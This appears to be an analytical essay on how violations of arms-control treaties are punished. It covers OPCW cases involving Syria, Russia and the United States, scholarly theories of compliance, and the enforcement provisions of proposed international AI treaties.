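This system removes the veto but still favours states that can gather votes. In April 2002 the Conference dismissed the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, at the urging of the United States, which accused him of mismanagement. Bustani had been trying to bring Iraq into the Convention, which might have complicated American plans for a war. Only 48 states, about a third of the members, voted to remove him, while seven voted against and 43 abstained. Asada (2014) recounts in *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed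 Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that a labour tribunal later set the dismissal aside because Bustani had not had a fair chance to defend himself.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) lets a member that is not satisfied with another's answers call for a special session of the Council. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory, and the inspectors can arrive in the country with as little as 12 hours' notice.

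The Council can stop such an inspection only within 12 hours, and only if 31 members, three quarters of the total, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them decline to stop it.

No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, although some proposed AI treaties borrow the idea. The inspected state is allowed to shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and several days can pass between the inspectors' arrival and their entry to the site. In that time, the state could remove or destroy a few kilograms of nerve agent. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accuser has helped to clear a violator and may have revealed how it gets its intelligence.

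Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets the conditions for the treaty's main penalties. The Conference may suspend a state's rights if the state fails to correct a problem by the Executive Council's deadline, and it may recommend collective measures if prohibited activity could seriously damage the treaty's purpose. It must inform the UN General Assembly and the Security Council "in cases of particular gravity", but the Security Council's permanent members have a veto there that they lack in the Conference.

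### The missed deadline of April 2012

The Convention gave its original members ten years to destroy their stocks and allowed extensions of up to five more, until 29 April 2012 at the latest. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. By the end of 2011, Russia had destroyed 60 per cent of its most dangerous category of weapons and the United States 90 per cent, according to the OPCW.

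Inspectors were watching the stocks in both countries, and neither government was hiding anything. Russia had started late, largely for lack of money. Safety rules, lawsuits and local opposition to incinerators had delayed the American programme by years, and its last two plants, in Colorado and Kentucky, were still years from finishing.

The Conference dealt with the problem in December 2011, before the deadline passed. Its decision, the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), contains no finding of violation. The text attributes the delay to "reasons that are unrelated to the commitment" of Russia, the United States and Libya, which was also late. It required each of them to:

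- submit a detailed plan with a completion date of its own choosing;
- report its progress at every regular session of the Council and every year to the Conference;
- invite the Council's chair, the director-general and a delegation to visit its destruction sites;
- go on paying for the destruction and for the inspectors who verified it.

The director-general also had to report separately, using the inspectors' data, so members did not have to rely on the three governments' accounts of their progress.

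The Conference adopted this arrangement by 101 votes to one, with Iran voting against. Iran wanted the Conference to recognise non-compliance, report it to the UN and set a short time limit. It had a sound legal point, since the Convention rules out any extension beyond 15 years. The condition for suspending the late states' rights under Article XII was not met, because the Council had never formally asked them to correct the problem by a set date. Asada calls the arrangement "an informal noncompliance procedure" in his subtitle, and argues that its legal basis was the Conference's general power to deal with any matter under the Convention.

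The leniency also extended to weak states:

| State | Declared stock (approximate) | Deadline missed | Destruction completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 tonnes | April 2007 | July 2007 |
| Libya | 1,400 tonnes | April 2012 | January 2018 |
| Russia | 40,000 tonnes | April 2012 | September 2017 |
| United States | 28,000 tonnes | April 2012 | July 2023 |

Albania told the Council two days before its deadline that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It did not ask for an extension, and it faced no penalty. Libya, delayed by a civil war and a broken heating unit, received the same reporting duties as the two great powers. This is one of the few cases in the record where a small state and a permanent member of the UN Security Council committed the same violation and met the same response.

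The evidence is limited because Albania had very little to destroy and was only three months late, while Libya benefited from being in the same decision as Russia and the United States. Members might have been harder on a weak state that was late with a large stockpile when no powerful state was also late. Still, leniency was reasonable for all four, because a penalty would not have sped up destruction, and weapons under inspection and awaiting destruction gave their owners little military advantage. The reporting system also worked fairly well. Russia missed its own target of December 2015 by less than two years, and the United States finished two months before the date it had chosen.

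### Chemical attacks in Syria

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia then helped broker an agreement under which Syria joined the Convention. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had taken them away by June 2014. The Ghouta attack broke the Geneva Protocol, but it came before the Convention bound Syria. But in April 2014, six months after Syria became a member, helicopters began dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns.

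The OPCW's fact-finding mission could establish whether a chemical weapon had been used but not who had used it. In August 2015, the Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to identify those responsible. The mechanism found that Syrian government forces had carried out three chlorine attacks and that the armed group Islamic State had used mustard gas. It also held the government responsible for the sarin attack of 4 April 2017 on Khan Shaykhun, which killed more than 80 people.

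In 2013 Russia voted for a Security Council resolution that promised measures under Chapter VII if anyone used chemical weapons in Syria. In 2017 it vetoed five draft resolutions about chemical weapons there. The first, which China also vetoed, would have imposed sanctions. The second would have condemned the Khan Shaykhun attack and demanded that Syria cooperate with investigators. The last three would have extended the investigative mechanism, which closed that November. Twelve Council members voted for the final draft, a Japanese proposal for just 30 more days.

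Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples that others collected. This was a weakness, but fighting in the area explains it, and laboratory tests had found impurities in the sarin that matched Syria's own stock. The weakness was also a reason to improve the investigation, but Russia's vetoes did not do that.

OPCW members then used their majority to bypass the veto. In June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 for a British proposal to let the Secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame. The Secretariat's new investigation team reported in April 2020 on three attacks on the town of Lataminah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in two of them and chlorine on a hospital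 in the third.

Three months later the Council adopted a decision against Syria with 29 votes, one more than it needed. The Council reasoned that the attacks showed "by direct implication" that Syria had kept undeclared weapons, as HSToday reported. It gave Syria 90 days to declare everything connected with the Lataminah attacks, disclose all its remaining chemical weapons and correct its original declaration, as Abdulghany describes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, but Syria did none of these things.

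In April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China and Iran were among those voting against. AP (2026) notes that no member had received this penalty before. Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Council and its right to stand for the Council or hold office, but it could still attend meetings and submit documents. Reuters (2026) called the suspension largely symbolic. In November 2023 the Conference added collective measures, recommending that members stop certain chemicals and equipment from reaching Syria.

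Majority voting made a finding and a penalty possible despite the Russian veto, but the penalty was very small. Suppose losing its votes was a penalty of S = 2 for Syria on the scale used earlier, where the gain from a violation was G = 30. Even if detection and punishment were certain, the expected penalty would be 2, and Syria would still gain from the violation. The suspension was also slow, coming seven years after the first chlorine attacks.

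The heavier penalties came from outside the OPCW. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and a year later it struck Syrian chemical sites with Britain and France after an attack on Douma. The Security Council had not authorised either operation. Chemical attacks became much rarer after 2018. The strikes may have contributed to this, but the Syrian government had also recaptured most of the areas it had been attacking with gas.

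### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Assad had declared 26 sites, but a UN official told the Security Council in January 2026 that more than 100 others might have been involved (the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). In May 2026 the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. This was the first destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). In early November a team identified what was probably production or delivery equipment.

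The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. It could not have done so under the original terms of the 2021 decision, which required Syria to complete all the measures first. Ten days before the vote, 19 of 26 issues were still unresolved, according to Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights. In November 2025, the Conference had removed this obstacle by allowing the Council to consider "any progress made". That decision, the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), states that it sets no precedent.

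The members were right to be flexible, since a government that no longer existed had caused the remaining problems, and a cooperative successor needed some reward. Iraq in the 1990s had much less reason to expect relief if it cooperated. But Syria also had more diplomatic support by 2026. Qatar sponsored the proposal with 66 other states, and the day before the vote the United States had announced that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. If Western countries had disliked the new government, an equally cooperative small state might have had to meet the original terms in full.

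### The accusations against Russia

In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died in July 2018 after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained it.

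The OPCW's laboratories tested samples at Britain's request and confirmed the British identification of the agent, but they did not determine who had made or used it. Russia denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation, which the Council rejected, with only six members in favour. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin must have authorised the attack. The inquiry had access to secret intelligence, but it was a British body judging an attack on British soil.

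Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia in August 2020. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok, and the OPCW confirmed a nerve agent of that type in his blood. A year later Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia under Article IX. Russia answered within days, mostly with questions of its own, and the accusers did not request a challenge inspection. Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. Britain told the Council in October 2026 that Russia had "highly likely" killed him with the toxin epibatidine (FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*), an accusation that is not an OPCW finding.

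The United States concluded in May 2024 that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, on the battlefield in Ukraine. It also accused them of firing tear gas into trenches to drive soldiers out. Police may use tear gas, but the Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. The OPCW confirmed tear gas in samples from Ukrainian positions in three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, but did not assign responsibility. Russia denies the accusations and accuses Ukraine of similar attacks. Ukraine says almost 3,000 of its soldiers have been affected, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

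Individual governments imposed the penalties. More than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats over Salisbury, and Russia expelled a similar number in return. The United States restricted sensitive exports and barred its banks from buying new Russian government bonds in foreign currencies. Britain imposed sanctions on Russia's chemical defence troops and their commander in 2024. The European Union has a sanctions list for chemical weapons cases anywhere in the world, which included 25 people and six companies in late 2025. Russia's economy has suffered much more from the sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine, which would have been imposed even if no chemical weapons had been used.

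Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Council in November 2023, when it won 65 votes, one short of the minimum. It failed again in each of the next three years. Its total fell to 51 in 2025 and to 46 on 24 November 2026, when Poland and Estonia took the two available seats (TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026)). Ukraine's foreign minister presented the 2025 result as a verdict on "a systematic violator" of the Convention. Members may well have been reacting to the war as a whole, since Russia also lost elections at the UN's aviation and shipping agencies in 2022 and 2023. Russia keeps its vote in the Conference and could return to the Council at any election.

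### Weighing the cases by seriousness

Syria's suspension in 2021 is more fairly compared with the treatment of Russia than with the mild treatment of the United States in 2011. Syria and Russia were both accused of using chemical weapons on people. The comparison with the United States is mostly between different offences, since destroying weapons late under inspection has little in common with dropping sarin on a town.

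Some of the difference between the penalties for Syria and Russia is justified. The Syrian attacks killed far more people, most of them civilians, than the Russian poisonings. Tear gas is also less deadly than sarin, though soldiers who leave a trench to escape the gas may be shot. International investigators named the Syrian air force as responsible for attacks, while no OPCW body has named Russia.

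But that last difference is partly a result of unequal enforcement. The members created a team to identify perpetrators in Syria and gave it no general mandate for other countries. Elsewhere, the Secretariat may help identify a perpetrator only if the state where the attack took place asks. In 2020 the Council inferred from Syria's attacks that Syria must have kept undeclared weapons. If the British inquiry is right, Russia used a nerve agent abroad months after the OPCW had certified its stock as destroyed, and the same inference applies. The Council has apparently never set Russia a deadline to correct its declaration, the step that led to Syria's suspension.

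The voting rules may have discouraged an attempt to suspend Russia. In the Conference, votes in favour must be at least double the votes against. If all 65 states that backed Russia in the 2023 election had opposed a suspension, it would have needed 130 votes, and there were only 128 other members. With 46 opponents, the number that backed Russia in 2026, it would need 92 votes, five more than the motion against Syria received. These figures are only a rough guide, because governments that backed Russia in a secret election might abstain or vote differently in the open. A suspension now looks difficult but possible, whereas Russia could block any Security Council penalty by itself.

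A suspension would hurt Russia about as little as it hurt Syria. Penalties outside the OPCW are much more unequal, because the United States, Britain and France could bomb Syrian air bases and laboratories, but no country was going to bomb a Russian laboratory over the Salisbury poisoning.

Russia also has a complaint about the voting. After the November 2026 election, its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, said that countries bound by one military alliance now held more than a third of the Council's seats (TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026)). He also called the election formula unfair, but that objection is weak because Russia received only 46 votes. If his count is right, though, the allies have at least 14 seats, enough to block a finding against any one of them if they vote together. The Soviet Union raised a similar worry about majority voting in 1946,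 and no serious accusation against the United States or a close ally has yet tested it at the OPCW.

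## How scholars explain who is punished

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention let Russia and the United States finish destroying their stocks years late, while the Security Council kept Iraq under sanctions for more than twelve years. Whether this difference in treatment makes sense depends partly on why states break treaties. In the 1990s, some scholars argued that most violations are problems for the parties to sort out together, while others replied that a treaty demanding real sacrifices will fail without penalties.

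### Violations as problems to manage

Chayes and Chayes (1993), two American lawyers who had both served in government, set out the first view in *On Compliance*. They concede that nobody can measure how well states keep their treaties overall. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the invasions against the borders it respected. They therefore adopt the working assumption that states generally intend to comply. To support it, they point out that governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, that officials save effort by following settled rules, and that states feel some obligation to obey the law.

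If deliberate cheating is rare, most violations must have other causes. One is ambiguity. The ABM Treaty required warning radars to be on the "periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably still the periphery. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to choose a site even farther from the border, at Krasnoyarsk. Another cause is incapacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help. States may also need more time to comply, as the United States did to destroy its chemical weapons.

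Chayes and Chayes conclude that clearer dispute procedures, technical and financial help, and more openness usually achieve more than punishment. They compare treaties to American speed limits, which the police enforce only enough to keep speeding within tolerable bounds. They say a serious violator faces repeated questioning until it runs out of excuses and must either comply or openly defy the treaty, which is "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state".

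The Krasnoyarsk radar is Chayes and Chayes's main example, but it only partly supports their argument. Soviet officials did run out of excuses, but the United States had also refused to conclude START while the radar stood, so the Soviets faced a penalty as well as persuasion. Chayes and Chayes also suggest that a grave violation by a major player may provoke a stronger response because it could bring down the whole treaty. The muted reaction to the Soviet biological weapons programme is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

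### Why demanding treaties may need penalties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agree that states mostly keep their treaties. Simmons wrote in a 1998 review that even some leading realists, who explain world politics mainly by power, would accept this. Scholars disagree about what this record proves.

Governments may choose treaties that they expect to find easy to keep. To illustrate the problem, Downs and his co-authors imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by three quarters has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts and finds about as many as in a neighbouring district that made no cuts, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

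Some scholars call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it. By this measure, some well-known arms agreements were shallow. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, roughly froze land-based missile launchers at the numbers the two superpowers already had or were building. SALT II, in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

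A deeper treaty usually makes cheating more profitable, so it needs a bigger threat behind it. Suppose a state gains G by cheating for one year, and the other parties answer by ending cooperation for T years, which costs the state c each year. If it values each year's results at a fraction δ of the previous year's, cheating does not pay when

G < c × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

With δ = 0.95, the value that Downs and colleagues use, two years of punishment deter a violation only if the violator gains less than 1.85c. Permanent punishment deters violations that gain less than 19c, which is the limit for punishment of this kind. In their example, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty cutting these by 5 per cent needs a threat of two periods of punishment, and even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

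The formula also shows how one penalty can have unequal effects. Suppose G is 30, and a weak state loses 5 for every year without cooperation while a strong one loses 1. Under permanent punishment, the weak state loses 95 and the strong state 19, so the penalty deters only the weak one. Downs and colleagues write that "fairness and justice must take a back seat to the correct disincentive". They mean that a penalty should be based on what the violator stands to gain. By that reasoning, a powerful state often needs a heavier penalty than a weak one.

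Their best evidence comes from trade, because governments deepened the same body of rules over several decades. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a state that lost a case could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments lowered trade barriers much further in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it.

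Downs and colleagues' chief military example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, an ambitious agreement that had no effective enforcement. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser were each about a fifth larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The United States justified the extra tonnage under another clause of the treaty, which is the kind of ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe. Downs and colleagues also cite the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it after the treaty had expired.

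The INF Treaty and START are also hard for Downs and his co-authors to explain, since both required deep cuts and neither set penalties. They answer that the cuts may look deeper than they were, because the political system that had built the weapons no longer existed. But that system still existed when Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in 1987. A better answer is that the parties feared punishment that the treaties didn't spell out. Dai, another political scientist, thinks Downs and his co-authors showed this about some American–Soviet agreements.

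Both sides cite the same success, the reduction of oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge with their ballast water, but many tankers exceeded the limits because nobody could monitor them. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and nearly all complied. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that was easy to check. Downs and colleagues add that ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because violations were both easy to detect and expensive, the case supports combining the two approaches.

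Chayes and Chayes also objected that only the major powers can impose sanctions by themselves, which makes the legitimacy of sanctions "deeply suspect". Downs and colleagues quote this objection but do not really answer it. The trade record supports their point. Between 1974 and 1994 the United States, on its own authority, imposed or threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to GATT. Few other members could have done the same to the United States.

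### Hughes's comparison of six cases

Neither article was written to explain why some violators are punished and others are not. Robert Hughes, a physicist at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, addressed that question in a personal capacity in 2022. He compared the responses to known cases under the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT with three models of how treaties work: the managerial model of Chayes and Chayes; the transformational model, which recommends starting with modest duties and many members and tightening the rules later; and a punitive model, which Hughes added.

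His main examples are two episodes from each treaty:

| Episode | Accused | Scale | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged release of crop-eating insects over Cuba, 1996 | United States | Small and unproven | Consultation in 1997, with no firm conclusion |
| Secret biological weapons programme | Soviet Union | Large | Accusations and talks, no sanctions |
| Missed deadline for destroying chemical weapons, 2012 | Russia, United States, Libya | Limited, and under inspection | New plans and regular reports |
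| Chemical attacks in Syria | Syria, with Russian support | Large | Investigations, vetoes, later loss of voting rights at the OPCW |
| Undeclared uranium and plutonium experiments | South Korea, an American ally | Small | Statement of concern, no finding |
| Secret nuclear programme | Iraq | Large | Finding, sanctions and forced disarmament |

Hughes found that the response to a violation depended on its scale and on who committed it. States answered large violations with the steps laid down in the treaty, but they dealt with small ones through consultation and cooperation, whatever the treaty said. He concluded that the permanent members of the Security Council and their allies are "fundamentally impervious to punitive measures".

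The Soviet case fits the first factor poorly. The violation was enormous, but no state used the Convention's complaint procedure, so the violator's identity seems to have mattered more than the scale of the violation.

### How far powerful states escape

The six cases make it difficult to separate the seriousness of a violation from the identity of the violator. All the small violations except Libya's involved a permanent member of the Security Council or an American ally, and Libya received the same terms as Russia and the United States. The leniency might be due to the minor offences or to the power of the accused. Romania and Albania help to separate these explanations. Neither belonged to a great power's alliance when Romania disclosed plutonium and Albania missed a destruction deadline, and neither was penalised. Scale therefore explains much of the leniency in minor cases, though the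 IAEA Board reported Romania to the Security Council and never reported South Korea.

The violator's identity matters more in grave cases, but there are few of them. Seven stand out since 1972: the Soviet biological programme, Russia's forbidden cruise missile, the Salisbury poisoning, and the weapons programmes or attacks of Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. The Security Council imposed sanctions in three of the seven, none against a permanent member. If three of the seven cases had been chosen at random, the choice would still have excluded all three Soviet and Russian cases about one time in nine (4 in 35). The count alone is therefore weak evidence, and the veto is a much stronger reason to believe Hughes.

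A powerful ally does not always protect a violator from punishment. Russia shielded Syria in the Security Council but could not prevent a majority at the OPCW from suspending Syria's vote. Protection also lasts only as long as the protector finds it worthwhile. China voted for sanctions on North Korea after protecting it for years. CGSR's *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition* (2026) considers how governments could respond if North Korea used chemical weapons against South Korea, and assesses the legal tools partly by whether Russia or China could obstruct them.

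Undetected violations could make the true inequality larger or smaller than it appears. Suppose strong and weak states each commit ten violations. Others detect eight by the weak states and penalise four, but detect only four by the strong states and penalise one. Weak states are then punished twice as often for detected violations (50 per cent against 25), but four times as often when undetected violations are counted (40 per cent against 10). The NPT requires inspections only of non-nuclear states, which tends to make the true inequality larger than it appears. But the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other more closely than anyone watched Iraq in the 1980s, which tends to make it smaller.

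A study of violations also misses conduct that a treaty never prohibited, such as the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Powerful states have the most say over the terms of the treaties they join, so their good compliance records may reflect easy terms.

The strongest evidence against Hughes's conclusion comes from costs imposed outside multilateral treaties. The Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar to save its arms talks with the United States. Western governments expelled Russian diplomats and restricted trade after the Salisbury poisoning, and Russia has since lost four elections to the OPCW's Executive Council, perhaps mainly because of its war in Ukraine. The United States lost its ability to restore UN sanctions on Iran after abandoning the nuclear deal. These costs make "impervious" too strong, but only the Soviet Union reversed its violation, and it did so to save talks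 with another superpower.

### Effectiveness and fairness

Unequal enforcement has a serious defence. A treaty needs members that can gather intelligence, pay for inspections and impose effective sanctions. States that can do this will do it only for a treaty that serves their interests, and they will not join one that could punish them. Weaker states still benefit, because a treaty that restrains their neighbours is better than no treaty.

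The NPT's record gives this argument some support. *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the treaty's future, reports that more than thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons but only nine have them, and credits American and Soviet leadership, including pressure on allies. Both superpowers acted in their own interest. They wanted to keep their military lead and their influence over allies, and to avoid being drawn into nuclear wars between weaker states.

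Enforcement can also help the states subject to it. Acton (2009) argued that a stronger response to nuclear violations would place no new burden on non-nuclear states that kept their promises, and would make them safer. Even weak enforcement may be useful. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Park, 2026) finds that inspections exposed North Korea's violations and gave other states a legitimate basis for responding, but could not stop it from leaving the NPT. This is a fair defence of inspection, although North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

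Powerful states sometimes join treaties that can punish them. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives no state a veto in its governing bodies. The United States accepted binding rulings at the WTO in 1995, but it later blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear new appeals. Great powers may be willing to risk penalties that are small, or that they expect to fall mostly on others, but resist when they start losing.

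The opposing argument, based on fairness, is that visible double standards make governments less willing to vote for penalties, carry out sanctions or accept new inspections, and may eventually lead some to leave the treaty. *Durable institution under fire?* cites research suggesting that states follow rules more consistently when they regard them as fair. It also links the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021, to frustration with the nuclear powers' slow disarmament. Institutions also need to look impartial. Revill and colleagues warn that improvised procedures are easier to attack when political tension is high. Russia attacked such procedures when the OPCW began to name those responsible for using chemical weapons in Syria.

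So far, there is much less evidence that unfairness drives states out of treaties than that it reduces their cooperation. Supporters of the 2021 treaty created an additional ban but stayed in the NPT. North Korea announced its withdrawal after inspectors had caught it cheating. Iranian officials complained in 2026 that nuclear-armed states never have to account for their arsenals, but Iran had also been bombed twice in under a year, which gives it a more direct reason to consider leaving.

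Strong states object to unpunished violations too. Ford (2022), in *Revisionist Challenges to Arms Control*, put enforcement first among three problems facing arms control. *Next Steps in Arms Control?* (Dodge, 2025) goes further, arguing that after Russia's violations of New START, the United States would be better off without arms control until it is more serious about punishing such conduct. If a powerful state can break a treaty with little penalty, its rival may lose interest in the next one.

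The defence of unequal enforcement also assumes that the great powers will cooperate to restrain other states. They often cooperated on the NPT during the later Cold War, and Russia and China still voted for sanctions on North Korea and Iran in 2006. *Durable institution under fire?* predicts that such agreement will become harder as power spreads among more states, although smaller countries may gain bargaining power. Russian vetoes have since ended the expert panels on both sets of sanctions. When the permanent members of the Security Council protect partners on opposing sides, weaker states still carry the NPT's unequal duties but lose much of the security that was supposed to justify them.

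## What proposed AI treaties say about violations, 2023–2026

No treaty in force both limits the development of advanced AI and penalises states that exceed the limit. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, opened for signature in 2024, does not restrict the size or abilities of models. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would, but no government has adopted one. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed only to hold talks.

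### Talks between the United States and China

After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington in late September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. An exchange of views and a channel leave very little for either government to violate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though its foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Apart from the name, the two governments' statements are nearly identical where ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them.

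Even the channel needs a lot of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that acts on a network by itself) breaking into computers in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the two countries' relations allow.

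Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would advance there. Its aims included sharing ways to test advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that on 20 November Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even a written rule would be hard to enforce, because a general who approves whatever the software recommends would still technically be involved.

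On the same day, Trump said that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Four days before the guardrails statement, his Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips.

Talks on autonomous weapons began much earlier but have not produced binding rules either. On 21 November a UN conference in Geneva agreed to continue talks for two more years on a possible accord covering weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had wanted to start negotiating a rule book. The conference works by consensus, so any participant can block a stronger text. Activists accused Russia and the United States of doing so, according to the Los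 Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Even a successful accord would not cover the training of large models, because it would regulate only weapons.

### Drafts that put off the question of penalties

In *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a ban on developing AI systems using more than an agreed amount of computation. States would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and promise not to race one another. The draft left enforcement to an international agency that did not exist and committed the parties only to negotiate its creation, much as the NPT commits its parties only to negotiate on disarmament.

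Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed the proposals of the next two years and in 2025 put forward a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". It would allow training above a compute threshold only with audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. A pause removes the danger if the developer obeys, but the developer loses only what it would have gained from the run. The remedy is therefore restorative in Iklé's sense. The developer's own government would presumably have to impose the pause, and that government may have wanted the model.

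Lawyers took up the subject in 2026. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argued that public warnings about AI from the leaders of AI companies demand urgent international legal efforts. Two months later, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that rules can constrain the development and deployment of the most advanced models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If so, outsiders could have a high chance of detecting a violation even in a powerful country, but an audit deters a government only if somebody will act on the violations it finds.

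### The treaty published with a book

Two drafts connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, are much more specific about penalties. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The book argues that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence (a system substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) with anything like present methods, it will cause human extinction. The draft treaty is intended as an illustration, and it acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

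The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much to train. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Governments must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which can refuse or pause them. Smaller runs need no approval. Governments must also place every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) in a declared facility that the agency monitors.

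The agency resembles the OPCW. Every party has a vote in a Conference, and a 15-member Executive Council makes most decisions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council also have permanent seats on the Executive Council, and the Conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms. No member has a veto. A finding of violation needs a simple majority, with at least ten members present. The draft doesn't specify whether this means a majority of all 15 members, which is eight, or of those who attend and vote, in which case six could be enough.

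A party that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The accuser may then take the matter to the council, and any party may request a challenge inspection. If a majority of the council approves the inspection, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Several thousand AI chips are also much harder to remove than a few kilograms of nerve agent.

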